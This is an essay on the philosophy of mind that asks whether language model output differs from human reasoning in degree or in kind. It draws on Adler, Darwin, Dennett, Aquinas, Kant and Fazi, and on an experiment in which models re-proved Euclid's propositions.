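# Whether human reasoning and language model output differ in degree or in kind

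## Degree, kind, and what a language model does

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how a language model's output relates to human reasoning. Some think the two differ in degree, so that a tool extended far enough becomes a thinker in its own right. Others think they differ in kind, because a mind takes in truth or meaning from the world while a machine recombines records of what minds have said, and no extension of the machine would change that. The dispute predates language models. Descartes thought it inconceivable that a machine could arrange words to answer sensibly whatever anyone said in its presence. Millière and Buckner (2026) observe in *The Philosophy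 of Language Models* that language models appear to challenge his view.

### The same proof twice

Euclid's *Elements*, from about 300 BC, proves 465 propositions, each from definitions, postulates, common notions and earlier propositions. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues had three language models prove all of them again. For each proposition, the model received the statement and a list of items it could cite, but not Euclid's proof. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole set three times. For fifteen propositions, it cited exactly the same items as Euclid in all three runs.

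In one of those fifteen cases, a person and a model each wrote a correct proof, and both proofs rest on the same earlier results. What would make these two acts the same or different in kind?

Comparing the models' proofs with Euclid's tells us little about whether the models reason. About 4.6% of the proofs match Euclid's exactly, another 68% follow his path at a finer or coarser level of detail, and 27% reach the result by a different valid route. The models also have a recognisable style, with about 40% of their citations going to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of Euclid's. But human mathematicians differ in style too, and nobody takes that to mean that only one of them is reasoning.

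A more serious worry is that the model remembered the proof. The *Elements* has been free online for decades, so the training text almost certainly includes it, and keeping Euclid's proof out of the prompt does not keep it out of the model. This would be retrieval: producing an answer by finding and recombining stored material that already contains it or something close to it. (A schoolchild who has learned the proof by heart retrieves it as well.)

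In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) designed a test to distinguish solving a problem from looking up its answer. They published ten questions from their own research whose proofs they had found but never posted or presented. In their preliminary trials, with one attempt per question, the best public models of early 2026 struggled with many of them. But in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Quanta Magazine described it as the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The model could not have looked up the answer, but it drew on existing ideas, so the result does not refute the view that models only recombine what already exists.

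### Three ways to differ

The most useful vocabulary for the question comes from the American philosopher Mortimer Adler's *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), a book about how humans differ from other animals. Adler restated his distinctions with everyday examples in *Intellect* (1990, reprinted 2020).

Two things differ in degree when both have some property and one has more of it. For example, one runway can be longer than another, and a third could always have a length in between. Two things differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, such as the backbone that distinguishes vertebrates from invertebrates.

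Some differences in kind are superficial. A person can walk on ice and has to swim in water, yet the molecules are the same in both. They move differently, and at a certain point on that continuous scale the solid becomes a liquid. Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, put Adler's idea in a form that amounts to this:

x has Q and y lacks Q, because P(x) ≥ N > P(y)

Here P is a property that comes in degrees, N is a threshold, and Q is the property that appears at or above the threshold. A difference in kind is radical when x has Q, y lacks it, and no such P and N are sufficient to explain why. Adler allowed that a graded property might still be necessary for a radical difference. For example, he granted that conceptual thought requires a brain of a certain size, but denied that the brain is sufficient for it.

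Adler hesitated to give any physical example of a radical difference because he expected that someone would find an underlying difference of degree. His one candidate was the human intellect. A rat can learn to respond to triangular shapes it sees, but a person can understand what a triangle is with none in sight. If that difference is radical, Adler wrote, it is "the one and only breach in the continuity of nature". Economos noticed that the clear examples of properties without degrees tend to be formal ones, such as odd and even. No whole number is slightly odd, and adding two to an odd number never produces an even one, however many times it is repeated.

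Adler also warned that some differences in kind are only apparent. In a 1966 lecture, *The continuity of nature*, he illustrated this with a colour spectrum that had some bands blacked out. The colours on either side of a blacked-out band look like separate kinds only because the shades between them are missing. He read Darwin's account of species the same way. So a wide gap between people and machines is weak evidence for a difference in kind.

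In arguments about language models, "a difference in kind" can mean a superficial difference or a radical one, and people often switch between the two without noticing. Suppose a critic says that a model keeps no memory from one conversation to the next. If so, that is a difference in kind by Adler's definition, because people have the property and the model lacks it. But an engineer might fix this by storing notes and feeding them back to the model. Adding capacities such as memory, feedback, tools and goals to a tool step by step is elaboration. Elaboration can cross a superficial difference, just as heating can turn ice into water. Only a radical difference rules that out, so a list of what models lack does not show that they will always lack it.

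Those who claim the difference between human reasoning and language model output is a matter of degree must also show that position on a continuous scale explains it. Showing that a scale runs from a pocket calculator to a mathematician is not enough, because a radical difference can have a scale as a necessary condition.

Economos found a weakness in the scheme. Taken literally, it makes every object radically different from every other, because each has its own place in space and time. It also makes a man with two arms different in kind from a man with one. The definitions are useful only once the disputants have said which property they mean and why it should count. One prover of Euclid has neurons and the other runs on silicon, which is a difference in kind, but that alone doesn't settle whether either was reasoning.

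Adler thought the human difference was radical, though he conceded in a 1967 lecture with the book's title that a machine able to converse like a person would prove him wrong. He did not require the machine to work like a brain. In a later chapter of *Intellect* he distinguished replication, which copies the process, from simulation, which achieves the same result by other means, as aeroplanes simulate the flight of birds. The fifteen matching proofs could be either, and finding out which requires looking at how the model produces them.

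### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through many layers. In each layer, the attention mechanism updates every token's vector with information from other tokens, weighted by how relevant they are. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information from "class" to the vector for "it".

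At the end the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A language model calculates the probability that a given token comes next, given all the tokens so far. After "To be or not to", the token "be" might get the highest probability. The program running the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure on the longer text. Opus's proofs of Euclid averaged 568 words, so a typical one took several hundred repetitions.

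The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. During pretraining, engineers run the network over a huge collection of text and code, often trillions of words, and compare its prediction at each point with the token that came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

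Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Engineers train it on examples of requests with good responses, and then on responses that human raters have ranked. For mathematics and code, they can also reward answers that a program has verified.

The most capable models learn in post-training to write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before the answer. A single pass through the layers has a fixed number of steps, and some problems need a longer sequence. Writing out a partial result extends the sequence because later passes take that result as input, much as a person works from a line on scratch paper. The comparison has limits, however. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the validity of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right.

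Finally, engineers can run a model as an agent, in a loop with tools. The model writes a request, for example to search a file or run some code. An ordinary program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, and these steps repeat until the task is finished. Engineers call such a system an "agent" whether or not it has goals of its own.

The Euclid experiment relied on a set-up of this general kind. A controlling workflow started a separate copy of the model for each proposition, with its own instructions and list of permitted citations. Another AI system sorted the finished proofs into categories, and two human experts reviewed all the proofs it had marked as wrong and a sample of the others. In each Opus run, between seven and ten proofs had real errors, and Li and colleagues sent those back until the model got them right. People therefore sometimes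 compare a human reasoner with a bare network and sometimes with a network plus a good deal of supporting software and some human checking, and claims about one of these systems may not hold for the other.

### Does it only predict the next word?

Millière and Buckner find two mistakes in the common argument that a language model does not reason because it only predicts the next word. They call this argument the redescription fallacy.

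One problem with describing a language model as a next-token predictor is that this leaves out post-training. When engineers reward a model for correct proofs, they select for correctness rather than resemblance to internet text. The model still produces one token at a time, but it has been trained to choose tokens by a different standard.

The objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more descendants, and one of its products is the eye. But the fact that eyes help organisms leave descendants does not explain how an eye forms an image, or show that eyes do not really see. Likewise, a network that has to predict the next line of an unfamiliar proof will do better if it can work out what follows. The objective rewards the right prediction whether the network reaches it by recalling a similar proof, by a crude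 statistical shortcut, or by something that deserves the name of inference.

Researchers have studied how models handle a small grammatical task. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is", a model has to match the verb to "keys" rather than to the nearer noun, "cabinet". When researchers erased the information about singular and plural from the models' internal activity, the models got worse at choosing the verb, which shows that they had been using that information. The model is predicting the next word, and it does so here by keeping track of whether the subject is plural.

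This shows only that one quick argument against model reasoning fails, not that models reason. The training set-up still matters. Mathematical results show limits on what this type of network can compute under given constraints, and it is reasonable to suspect that training on text restricts what a model can represent. Good performance does not settle the question either, because models sometimes pass a test and then fail a trivial rewording of it. Answering most of the interesting questions requires experiments on the trained system.

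### Four questions

Adler complained that "think" has so many meanings that the answer to "Can machines think?" is yes in some senses and no in others. That question combines at least four others, which the Euclid case can separate. Did the model reason, meaning that its later steps depended on what the earlier ones supported, and not just on which phrases tend to go together? Did it understand the proof, meaning that "triangle" was about triangles and it grasped what a triangle is? Did it act, meaning that it pursued the proof as a goal that was in some sense its own? And was it conscious, meaning that there was something it was like to be that system while it worked?

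The answers for reasoning, emotion and consciousness need not agree. Adler credited animals with desires and emotions but denied them conceptual thought. He also said that a machine's inability to laugh or weep has no bearing on a test of its intellect. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious, but no comparable agreement on whether they reason. They add that even if systems built on language models have some limited agency, this would not imply that they are conscious.

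Some philosophers argue that the questions are connected. If reasoning means revising beliefs in light of other beliefs held as reasons, a system without beliefs cannot reason, however good its proofs are. Others hold that understanding depends on reception, which means taking in how things are from the things themselves. On that view, a model that only ever had people's writing to go on could get every proposition in Euclid right and understand none of them.

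## The case for a difference of degree

The idea that minds differ only in degree comes from biology. Charles Darwin granted in *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874) that the gap between any human mind and the highest animal's is immense. He wrote that an ape might plan a raid on a garden or crack a nut with a stone, but could not solve a mathematical problem or follow a train of metaphysical reasoning. He still concluded that the difference "certainly is one of degree and not of kind".

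Darwin's main evidence was that other animals also have the faculties people are proud of, including love, memory, attention, curiosity, imitation and reason, some in a rudimentary form and some well developed. He also pointed out that a very large gap can still be a gap of degree. He thought a lamprey and an ape differ more in mental power than an ape and a person do, yet countless intermediate species fill the wider gap.

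Darwin doubted that any mental power was unique to humans. If self-consciousness or the ability to form general concepts did turn out to be unique, he thought it was probably a by-product of other highly developed faculties, which in turn came mainly from long use of language. In Adler's terms, that would be a superficial difference of kind. Someone who holds the continuity view can therefore accept that people do things no animal can do at all, as long as they deny that the difference is radical.

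### From thermostats to people

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett applied the same thinking to machines. His Atlantic essay *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* (2012) paired Darwin with the mathematician Alan Turing. "Computer" was once a job title, and the job required an understanding of mathematics. Dennett wrote that Turing realised one could break this work into mechanical steps that required no understanding. Natural selection likewise produces complex organisms without understanding anything. Dennett called this "competence without comprehension".

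Dennett thought human comprehension was patchy too, so patchy comprehension would not by itself separate machines from people. Big Think quotes him as saying that there is "no principled line above which true comprehension is to be found", even in people. A small child "sorta" understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor". She may know that doctors see sick people without knowing what a diagnosis is.

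Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, had already given a theory of belief that works this way. He described three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, you use what it is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, you assume that it will work as its designer intended, which is how almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and then what it would do to get what it wants.

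For Dennett, a believer is any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously", and nothing more is needed. He had set a lower bar in *Intentional Systems* (1971), where the strategy only had to work "at least sometimes". Reliability and volume both come in degrees, and his own examples show how they increase:

- A thermostat turns off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough. It has one belief on one subject, and anyone who knows the design can predict its behaviour just as well.
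- A clam keeps its shell shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed.
- A chess computer refuses to take your knight because it knows that it would later lose its rook. Working through the circuits would be hopeless for a human opponent, so the intentional stance is now doing something useful.
- A mammal has enough beliefs and preferences that thinking about them helps people build better traps.
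- A person can want a two-egg mushroom omelette with French bread and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy. Dennett doubted that any creature could have so specific a desire without language.

*The Intentional Stance* (2014), a critic's blog post, summarises Dennett's position as the view that there is no "magic moment" in such a series when real rational agents appear. The critic wasn't persuaded, and suggested that it might be more productive to think of the chess computer as something people designed to simulate a chess player.

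A worse problem for Dennett is that his strategy also works on things that plainly have no beliefs. If useful predictions were enough to show that something has desires, lightning would have them. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best path.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* contains a test called the unity condition. An animal gets food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. "It wants food and does what it thinks will provide some" covers all of these cases, and no single chemical explanation covers only these cases. A thermostat seems to fail the test, because one temperature-sensitive switch accounts for everything it does. A language model does better. It answers "Paris" whether it is asked for the capital of France in English, in Japanese or as a crossword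 clue. Next-token prediction produces all three answers, but it also produces every other output, so it doesn't identify what these three have in common.

Even a system that passes this test might work in the wrong way. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that converses by looking up each reply in a database of all possible exchanges. We could predict its conversation as well as a person's using the intentional stance, yet it is hard to accept that it believes anything. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not Blockheads, since they produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But the example still counts against Dennett's definition, because whether a system has beliefs seems to depend partly on how it produces its behaviour, which predictive success alone doesn't reveal.

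### What follows from an answer

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a bolder claim about language models and start from something very ordinary. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you that it is Paris. They think this is a plain observation, and that a good deal follows from it:

answering → acting → having intentions → having goals

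answering reliably and correctly → knowing → believing

Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, "on par with humans". They argue that answering a question is a speech act, and so an action. Actions have intentions behind them, and anything with an intention has the goal of carrying it out. Anything that reliably gets questions on a topic right knows about the topic, and it believes what it knows. A system that can choose actions to suit its goals and answers to suit the questions can reason. Cappelen and Dever treat each of these steps as a reasonable inference that would take strong evidence to overturn, not as true by definition.

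Cappelen and Dever also deny that strange mistakes show the absence of a mind. Small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, but nobody doubts that they think. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect recall who decide that humans have no minds because humans can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago.

The argument is weakest in its use of the word "answer". A pocket calculator gives the right answer to 7 × 8 and similar questions. If that counts as answering, the argument implies that the calculator has beliefs and goals. If it doesn't, answering must involve something more, such as saying a thing because one takes it to be true, and people disagree about whether ChatGPT does that. Cappelen and Dever argue that people who say ChatGPT understands them are speaking literally and sincerely. That may be right, but those people could still be wrong about ChatGPT.

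With Dennett's "sorta", the argument can treat beliefs and goals as matters of degree. A calculator answers questions only in a very limited sense, so it has beliefs and goals only in a very limited sense. A model that can explain an answer, defend it and withdraw it when corrected has them in a fuller sense. This version of the argument is easier to believe, but it no longer establishes how far up the scale ChatGPT is, which the claim that it is "on par with humans" requires.

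### What language adds

Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, offers an explanation of why language models differ from chess computers, which have existed for decades without being mistaken for general thinkers. He focuses on domain-general reasoning, which combines information about, for example, places, numbers, causes and other people's goals in a single inference. He asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. Answering requires some knowledge of geometry, physics and toilet paper.

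Rothschild argues that only AI systems with extensive training on language reason well across domains, and attributes this to the way language compresses information. Thirty seconds of a poor-quality video call takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while all of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. A sentence leaves out almost everything about a scene except what people care about, so a system has far fewer possibilities to consider when it works out what comes next.

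If this is right, people and language models both rely on language for some of their reasoning. It would also support Darwin's guess that unusual mental powers come from the use of language. But the evidence about people is indirect. Rothschild leaves open how much human thought depends on language, and notes that the models learn from far more text than anyone could take in over a lifetime. The models might reach similar conclusions in a different way.

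His argument also complicates the idea of a smooth scale. He agrees with Dennett's 1996 speculation that adding language to a mind may change it so much that calling both versions "minds" is a mistake. On that view, the largest break is between systems with and without language, and language models are on the same side as people. A gradualist can accept this as long as the break is superficial.

Rothschild also gives a reason to doubt confident claims about what neural networks can never do. In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were "principled reasons" why networks of this general type could not explain structured thinking. Rothschild thinks the success of language models has made that dismissal untenable.

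### Thinking without consciousness

In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) argues that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness, and that where they do, they need only forms of access consciousness that current models can have. Block distinguished access consciousness, which is information being available to many parts of a mind at once, from phenomenal consciousness, which is the first-person experience of what it is like to be you. Access consciousness can be described entirely from the outside. Masley thinks the common feeling that thinking requires someone to be there doing it conflates the two. He does not argue that the models have experiences.

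Masley calls the opposing view "folk-Cartesianism". On this view, the mind is one inseparable package held together by an inner observer, so anything without the observer must lack the rest. Masley thinks that being human-like is instead a combination of many simpler properties, none of which is human-like on its own. This allows for partial cases, such as his own ability to think, even though he can't think the way Einstein could.

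Masley compares thinking to lifting. Only people and some animals used to lift things, but now nobody objects to saying that a forklift does, so a word can extend to machines without implying that there is a person inside. The comparison works because lifting is defined by its result, which is that the load goes up. Proving a theorem may be similar, but understanding may not be. People who think understanding requires reception will say that it depends on how the prover reached the result. If Masley is right about consciousness, he removes one reason for thinking that the difference is radical, but the other reasons need separate replies.

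The cognitive neuroscientist Fleming (2026) makes a more modest case in *Unconscious by default*. He thinks that scientists will have to study AI models in psychological terms, and that doing so is "not wild anthropomorphism", because the models have developed capacities that people firmly associated with the human mind only a few years ago. He finds both "of course AI is not conscious" and "your AI is probably already conscious" dubious.

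### The argument from the missing line

Behind much of this is an argument about boundaries. Darwin asked at what age an infant gains the power of abstraction or becomes self-conscious. "We cannot answer", he wrote, and he thought the same was true of the scale of living things. Dennett's remark that there is no principled line extends the point to machines. Written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

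1. A thermostat does not understand anything, and an adult human does.
2. A series of small steps connects the two.
3. No single step is large enough to turn something that does not understand into something that does.
4. So there is no sharp line between what understands and what does not.
5. So the difference between a thermostat and an adult is one of degree and not of kind.

The last step doesn't follow. Daylight fades gradually, and nobody can name the second at which day becomes night, yet midnight is dark and noon is not. Economos's formula for a superficial difference of kind has an exact threshold, N, but a vague one, like the level of light below which it is dark, would work just as well.

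Darwin's evidence for step 3 was that nobody can say when abstraction begins in a child, but failing to find a line doesn't show that there isn't one. And if small steps never make any difference, repeating the argument shows that the adult doesn't understand either. This is the sorites paradox, in which taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else, yet eventually there is no heap. A gradualist should say instead that each step makes a small difference, which is what "sorta" expresses.

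Step 2 is easy to accept for infants, since every adult was once an infant, but much less obvious for thermostats. A series can proceed in small steps without ever reaching a given endpoint, like Economos's odd numbers, so the claim that adding capacities to a tool eventually produces an agent needs its own evidence.

A better version of the argument assumes that a series runs from no understanding to understanding and that only graded properties change along the way. If so, those properties explain the difference, and it can't be radical. The second assumption is controversial, because Adler held that conceptual thought requires something besides a brain. Children's gradual development does not refute him, but it puts some pressure on him to say what else is required and when it appears.

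### Degree of what?

Anyone who says that people have more of something than language models has to say what it is. Darwin's answer relied on common descent. If a dog and a person inherited their memory from a common ancestor, it makes sense to treat the two as versions of one capacity, and the ancestors in between supply the intermediate steps. People and language models have no common ancestor. Engineers made the models out of human writing, so the models inherited something from people, but not necessarily the process by which people wrote it. Putting people and models on one scale therefore takes a different argument from Darwin's.

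Ranking even animals on a single scale has gone out of favour. Leadbeater and Thornton (2025) write in *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* that modern biologists treat every living species as the endpoint of its own line of evolution. They note that Darwin held this view less firmly about minds, which he ranked by their similarity to ours.

Research on animals shows that a word like "memory" can cover separate abilities. *Heliconius* butterflies have unusually large mushroom bodies, brain structures involved in learning, and remember what they have seen for longer than related species do. But in tests they learned smells no better than their relatives. Similar behaviour can also have different causes. A gull that opens a crisp bag performs a sequence of actions, but it may have learned only a chain of associations, each step rewarding in itself, without representing the sequence as a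 whole. If we need this caution when comparing animals that share most of their evolutionary history, we need it more when comparing people with language models.

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, went further and argued that Darwin was wrong about the animals themselves. In their view, many animals can judge whether things look alike, but only humans can compare the roles that things play in a relation. Preschool children see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although nests and doghouses look nothing alike.

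Some animals do pass tests that seem to require this. In one, the animal sees a pair of identical objects, AA, and has to choose BB over CD. If it sees two different objects, EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could succeed without any concept of sameness, by estimating how much variety each display contains and picking the one that matches. The usual measure of variety is entropy:

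H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is icon i's share of the display. If all the icons are identical, H is 0, however many there are. If all are different, H is 4 bits for sixteen icons but only 1 bit for two. So an animal that relies on variety should find it much harder to tell different icons from identical ones when the display has two icons than when it has sixteen.

Penn and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment that fits this prediction. Fagot and colleagues trained two baboons and two people on displays of sixteen icons, and all four learned the task and applied it to new icons. The researchers then cut the sample display to two icons. The people did about as well as before, but the baboons fell to chance when the two icons were different. When the icons were the same, the baboons did as well as ever. The experiment tested only two baboons, but other experiments found that pigeons and baboons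 also do much better with sixteen items than with two on a simpler same-or-different task.

Critics replied in the same issue of the journal. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggested that animals might reason better about relations if they had the early experience that prepares children for it, which has yet to be identified. According to *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), the gap looks sharp because all our closest relatives are extinct. This is the same idea as Adler's blacked-out spectrum, but it doesn't establish what those relatives could do.

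The best reply for the continuity view comes from Penn and colleagues themselves. They accept that evolution contains no unbridgeable gaps, and they trace the human abilities in part to a "difference in degree" in how closely a brain approximates a physical symbol system, which manipulates symbols according to rules. If they are right, people have some abilities that animals lack, but the gap rests on a graded property, which makes it a superficial difference of kind. Darwin's remarks about language had already left room for such a difference.

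The continuity view can take the same approach to language models, dropping the single scale and comparing capacities one at a time. Dennett, in *Kinds of Minds* (1996), described human minds as "woven from many different strands", like those of other animals in many respects and utterly unlike them in others. For reasoning, the strand might be how far each step depends on what the earlier steps support, and how well that dependence holds up when the topic and wording change. Both people and models vary in this, and measuring it doesn't require a shared ancestor. A gradualist would still have to show that the same underlying property explains success in both, since the baboons and the people both passed the sixteen-icon test, but apparently for different reasons.

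## The case that minds receive what machines only retrieve

Anyone who thinks the difference between people and language models is radical has to name something that models lack and that no further development could give them. One old answer is reception. On this view, a person's understanding of what a horse is comes from horses themselves, while a language model has only what people wrote about horses.

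### The mind that takes on forms

The idea goes back to Aristotle's *De Anima* (*On the Soul*), from the fourth century BC, which models thinking on perceiving. In his account, when you look at a white wall, your eye takes on its whiteness but none of its plaster. The thinking part of the soul must likewise be "capable of receiving the form of an object", meaning whatever makes it the kind of thing it is, without becoming that object. A University of Vermont teaching commentary, *de Anima 3.4 (429a10-429b9) (Understanding)*, compares this to a blueprint, which has the form of a house but none of its matter.

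Aristotle thought that a mind able to take on any form could have no fixed character of its own, because that character would get in the way. He concluded that thought, unlike sight, has no bodily organ. In support, he observed that a loud noise leaves us less able to hear for a moment, but thinking about something highly intelligible leaves us more able to think about other things. This is weak evidence, since hard thinking tires people too. The University of Vermont commentary also notes that bronze can become a statue but not "father of Sam", so it is hard to imagine what sort of thing could take on every form.

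Thomas Aquinas developed the theory in the thirteenth century. In *Question 79. The intellectual powers* (New Advent), part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he agreed with Aristotle that to understand is in a way to be passive. He meant only that the mind receives something it had the capacity to receive and loses nothing, whereas water loses its coolness when it heats up. The power that receives is the possible intellect, which at first is "like a clean tablet on which nothing is written".

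Aquinas thought the mind must do more than receive, because the things we meet are not yet in a state that it can understand. In a field, you see one brown horse of a certain size. To understand what a horse is, you have to leave out the colour, the size and the field. Aquinas called this abstraction and assigned it to a second power, the agent intellect. On his reading, Plato did not need such a power because he thought forms exist separately from matter and are already intelligible.

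In *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2013) illustrates what abstraction achieves by comparing a mental picture of a circle, which always has some particular size, with the concept of a circle, which applies to all circles. He adds that anyone can understand the difference between a figure with 1,000 sides and one with 1,002, even though nobody can picture it.

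Ayala (2018), in *The Agent Intellect in Aquinas*, argues that the agent intellect makes it possible to receive objective content, and is not itself a form that the mind brings to things. On this reading, the mind can do all this work and still be receiving. Aquinas's account therefore requires a human knower to have both contact with things and a power to draw out what is general in them. Contact alone is not enough, since a camera can record many horses without understanding anything about them.

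### Pieper, Kant and Weil

In *Leisure, the Basis of Culture* (1948), the German Catholic philosopher Josef Pieper drew on this tradition to distinguish two ways of knowing. *Ratio* is the power to search, compare and draw conclusions, while *intellectus* is the power to simply see that something is so, as an eye takes in a landscape. He thought human knowing involves both. Aquinas had similarly written that the human soul "reaches to the understanding of truth by arguing", whereas angels understand all at once.

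Pieper's contrast suggests that a language model writing a chain of thought imitates *ratio*, step after step, and never arrives at a moment of seeing. But nobody can observe that moment from outside, even in another person. We infer it from what the person can do next, such as spotting a mistake or applying the idea somewhere new, and a model can sometimes do those things as well.

Immanuel Kant also thought knowledge had two sources, but he divided them differently. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), receptivity is the capacity to receive impressions through the senses, and spontaneity is the capacity to think about objects using concepts. Knowledge needs both: "Thoughts without content are empty, intuitions without concepts are blind." Kant used "intuitions" to mean what the senses supply.

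Kant agrees with Aquinas only in part. He thought the mind supplies much of the order in what we experience, and that we know things as they appear to us, not as they are in themselves. But his account gives a reason to doubt a system trained only on text, which might have a great deal of conceptual structure but nothing from the senses to organise.

The French philosopher Simone Weil (1909–1943) described reception as something a person has to work at. In an essay on school studies, she defined attention as suspending one's own thought and leaving it empty and ready to receive the object. She blamed bad translations and absurd answers in geometry on seizing an idea too early, which shuts out the truth. A critic could say that language models only ever seize the next plausible idea. But Weil was writing about students, and she thought they often worked this way. If understanding requires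 her kind of attention, much of what people say and write also falls short.

### Turning reception into an argument

None of these philosophers was writing about language models. An argument against the models that draws on them might go as follows:

1. To understand a thing, a mind must take in what it is from the thing itself.
2. A language model gets its internal states from records of what other people understood.
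3. A record of someone's understanding of a thing is not the thing.
4. So a language model does not understand the things it writes about.
5. More records, or better ways of processing them, would not change this. So the model will never understand, however much engineers add.

A philosopher's 2024 essay in Public Discourse defends a view close to this one. It follows Aquinas in treating understanding as "the unity of a mind with the very nature of things". We may think about individual horses, such as Bucephalus or Secretariat, but what we understand is the nature they share. According to the essay, a language model "merely synthesizes our representations" and does not try to grasp the world at all. The essay compares the model's output to an echo in a cave, which is not the rocks speaking.

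The example of angels is meant to answer the charge that people who deny that machines think may just be assuming that only creatures like us can. Aquinas's angels have no bodies, senses or brains, and he still counted them as more intelligent than people, so his theory does not tie intelligence to biology. But the example also makes it harder to rest the case against machines on experience. According to the Public Discourse essay, angels have complete understanding from the moment of their creation, without investigating anything. If so, sensory experience is how humans come to understand, not part of understanding itself, and a machine's lack of senses would not be what prevents it from understanding.

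Step 1 is too strong as it stands. Most people learn everything they know about ancient Rome from other people's records, and some of them seem to understand it quite well. A defender can reply that these readers use their first-hand experience of cities, quarrels and hunger to make sense of what they read. This is reasonable, but it weakens the requirement from direct experience of each thing to enough direct experience to build on, and the defender then has to say how much is enough.

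Mathematics is a problem for step 3. A travel diary only describes a mountain, but someone reading a proof in Euclid has the proof itself in front of them. If a mind can receive a proof from anything, it can presumably receive it from a page.

There are also two reasons to doubt step 2. The first is that training may be an indirect way for the world to inform the model. People write that stones sink because stones do sink, so facts about stones help determine what a model learns. Similarly, if the blueprint can carry the form of a house, a builder who has never seen the house can get its form from the blueprint. The second reason is post-training. When engineers reward a model for proofs that a program has checked, the program rejects a bad step because it doesn't follow, so the correction comes from the mathematics rather than from what anyone has written about it.

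Feser would not accept that a causal connection is enough. He borrows an example from the philosopher John Haldane. Triangles and closed, straight-sided figures with three sides are the same figures, so they have the same effects on the world, but having three angles and having three sides are different ideas. Contact with the figures alone could not determine which idea a system had in mind. This is a real problem for simple causal theories of meaning, but it is an odd objection to training on text. People use "triangular" and "three-sided" in different sentences and define them differently, so text contains information about the difference between the two ideas that the figures themselves don't.

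### A world inside the model

The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi accepts that models have no direct access to the world but denies that they only repackage what people have said. In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi starts from what Kant called synthesis, the activity of combining separate representations into a whole. For Kant, perceptions become experience only when something combines them.

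Fazi argues that language models carry out a synthesis of their own. She thinks the relations that a model builds among its word vectors form a coherent internal reality, which she calls "a world", as opposed to "the world". For Kant, the unity of experience depends on an "I think" that can accompany all of a person's thoughts. Fazi writes that a model's unity is instead that "of a structure, not of a self". She reserves judgement on whether models understand anything.

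If Fazi is right, it is misleading to describe a model as a store of other people's sentences, because training produces an organisation that none of those sentences contained. But her view does not rebut the argument from reception, and in one respect it supports that argument. In Kant's terms, she gives the model something like the organising half of knowledge but leaves out the receiving half, and Kant would have said that the model's thoughts were therefore empty.

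Fazi's critic Shane Denson thinks the model's world is not so separate from ours. As Fazi reports his view, calling a model's false statement a hallucination already assumes that the statement was about a world we share with the model, since otherwise it could not be wrong. Fazi replies that the error exists only for the human reader, and that relative to the model, the output is true as long as it fits the model's own representations.

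Denson's point shows that we treat the models' sentences as being about our world, but not that the models do. Fazi's reply, though, seems to go too far in the other direction. Facts about the world, recorded in text, helped shape the internal structure she describes, and engineers correct models for saying false things as well as incoherent ones. Whether this amounts to contact with the world depends partly on what models represent internally, which is an empirical question.

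### Larrey and Leo XIV

Philip Larrey, a Catholic priest who teaches philosophy at Boston College, writes that the gap between how people reason and what machines do is "not simply one of degree but of kind". He argues that human knowing begins with experience, then moves to understanding and finally to judgement, where we ask whether our ideas match reality. A language model computes relationships among symbols and produces something that resembles understanding.

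Larrey thinks that hallucinations support his view. He says they reveal something essential about the system and are not accidental glitches in an otherwise human-like intellect. "Truth is not the interior norm by which the machine knows", he writes, and any accuracy it has comes from outside, through data, training and feedback.

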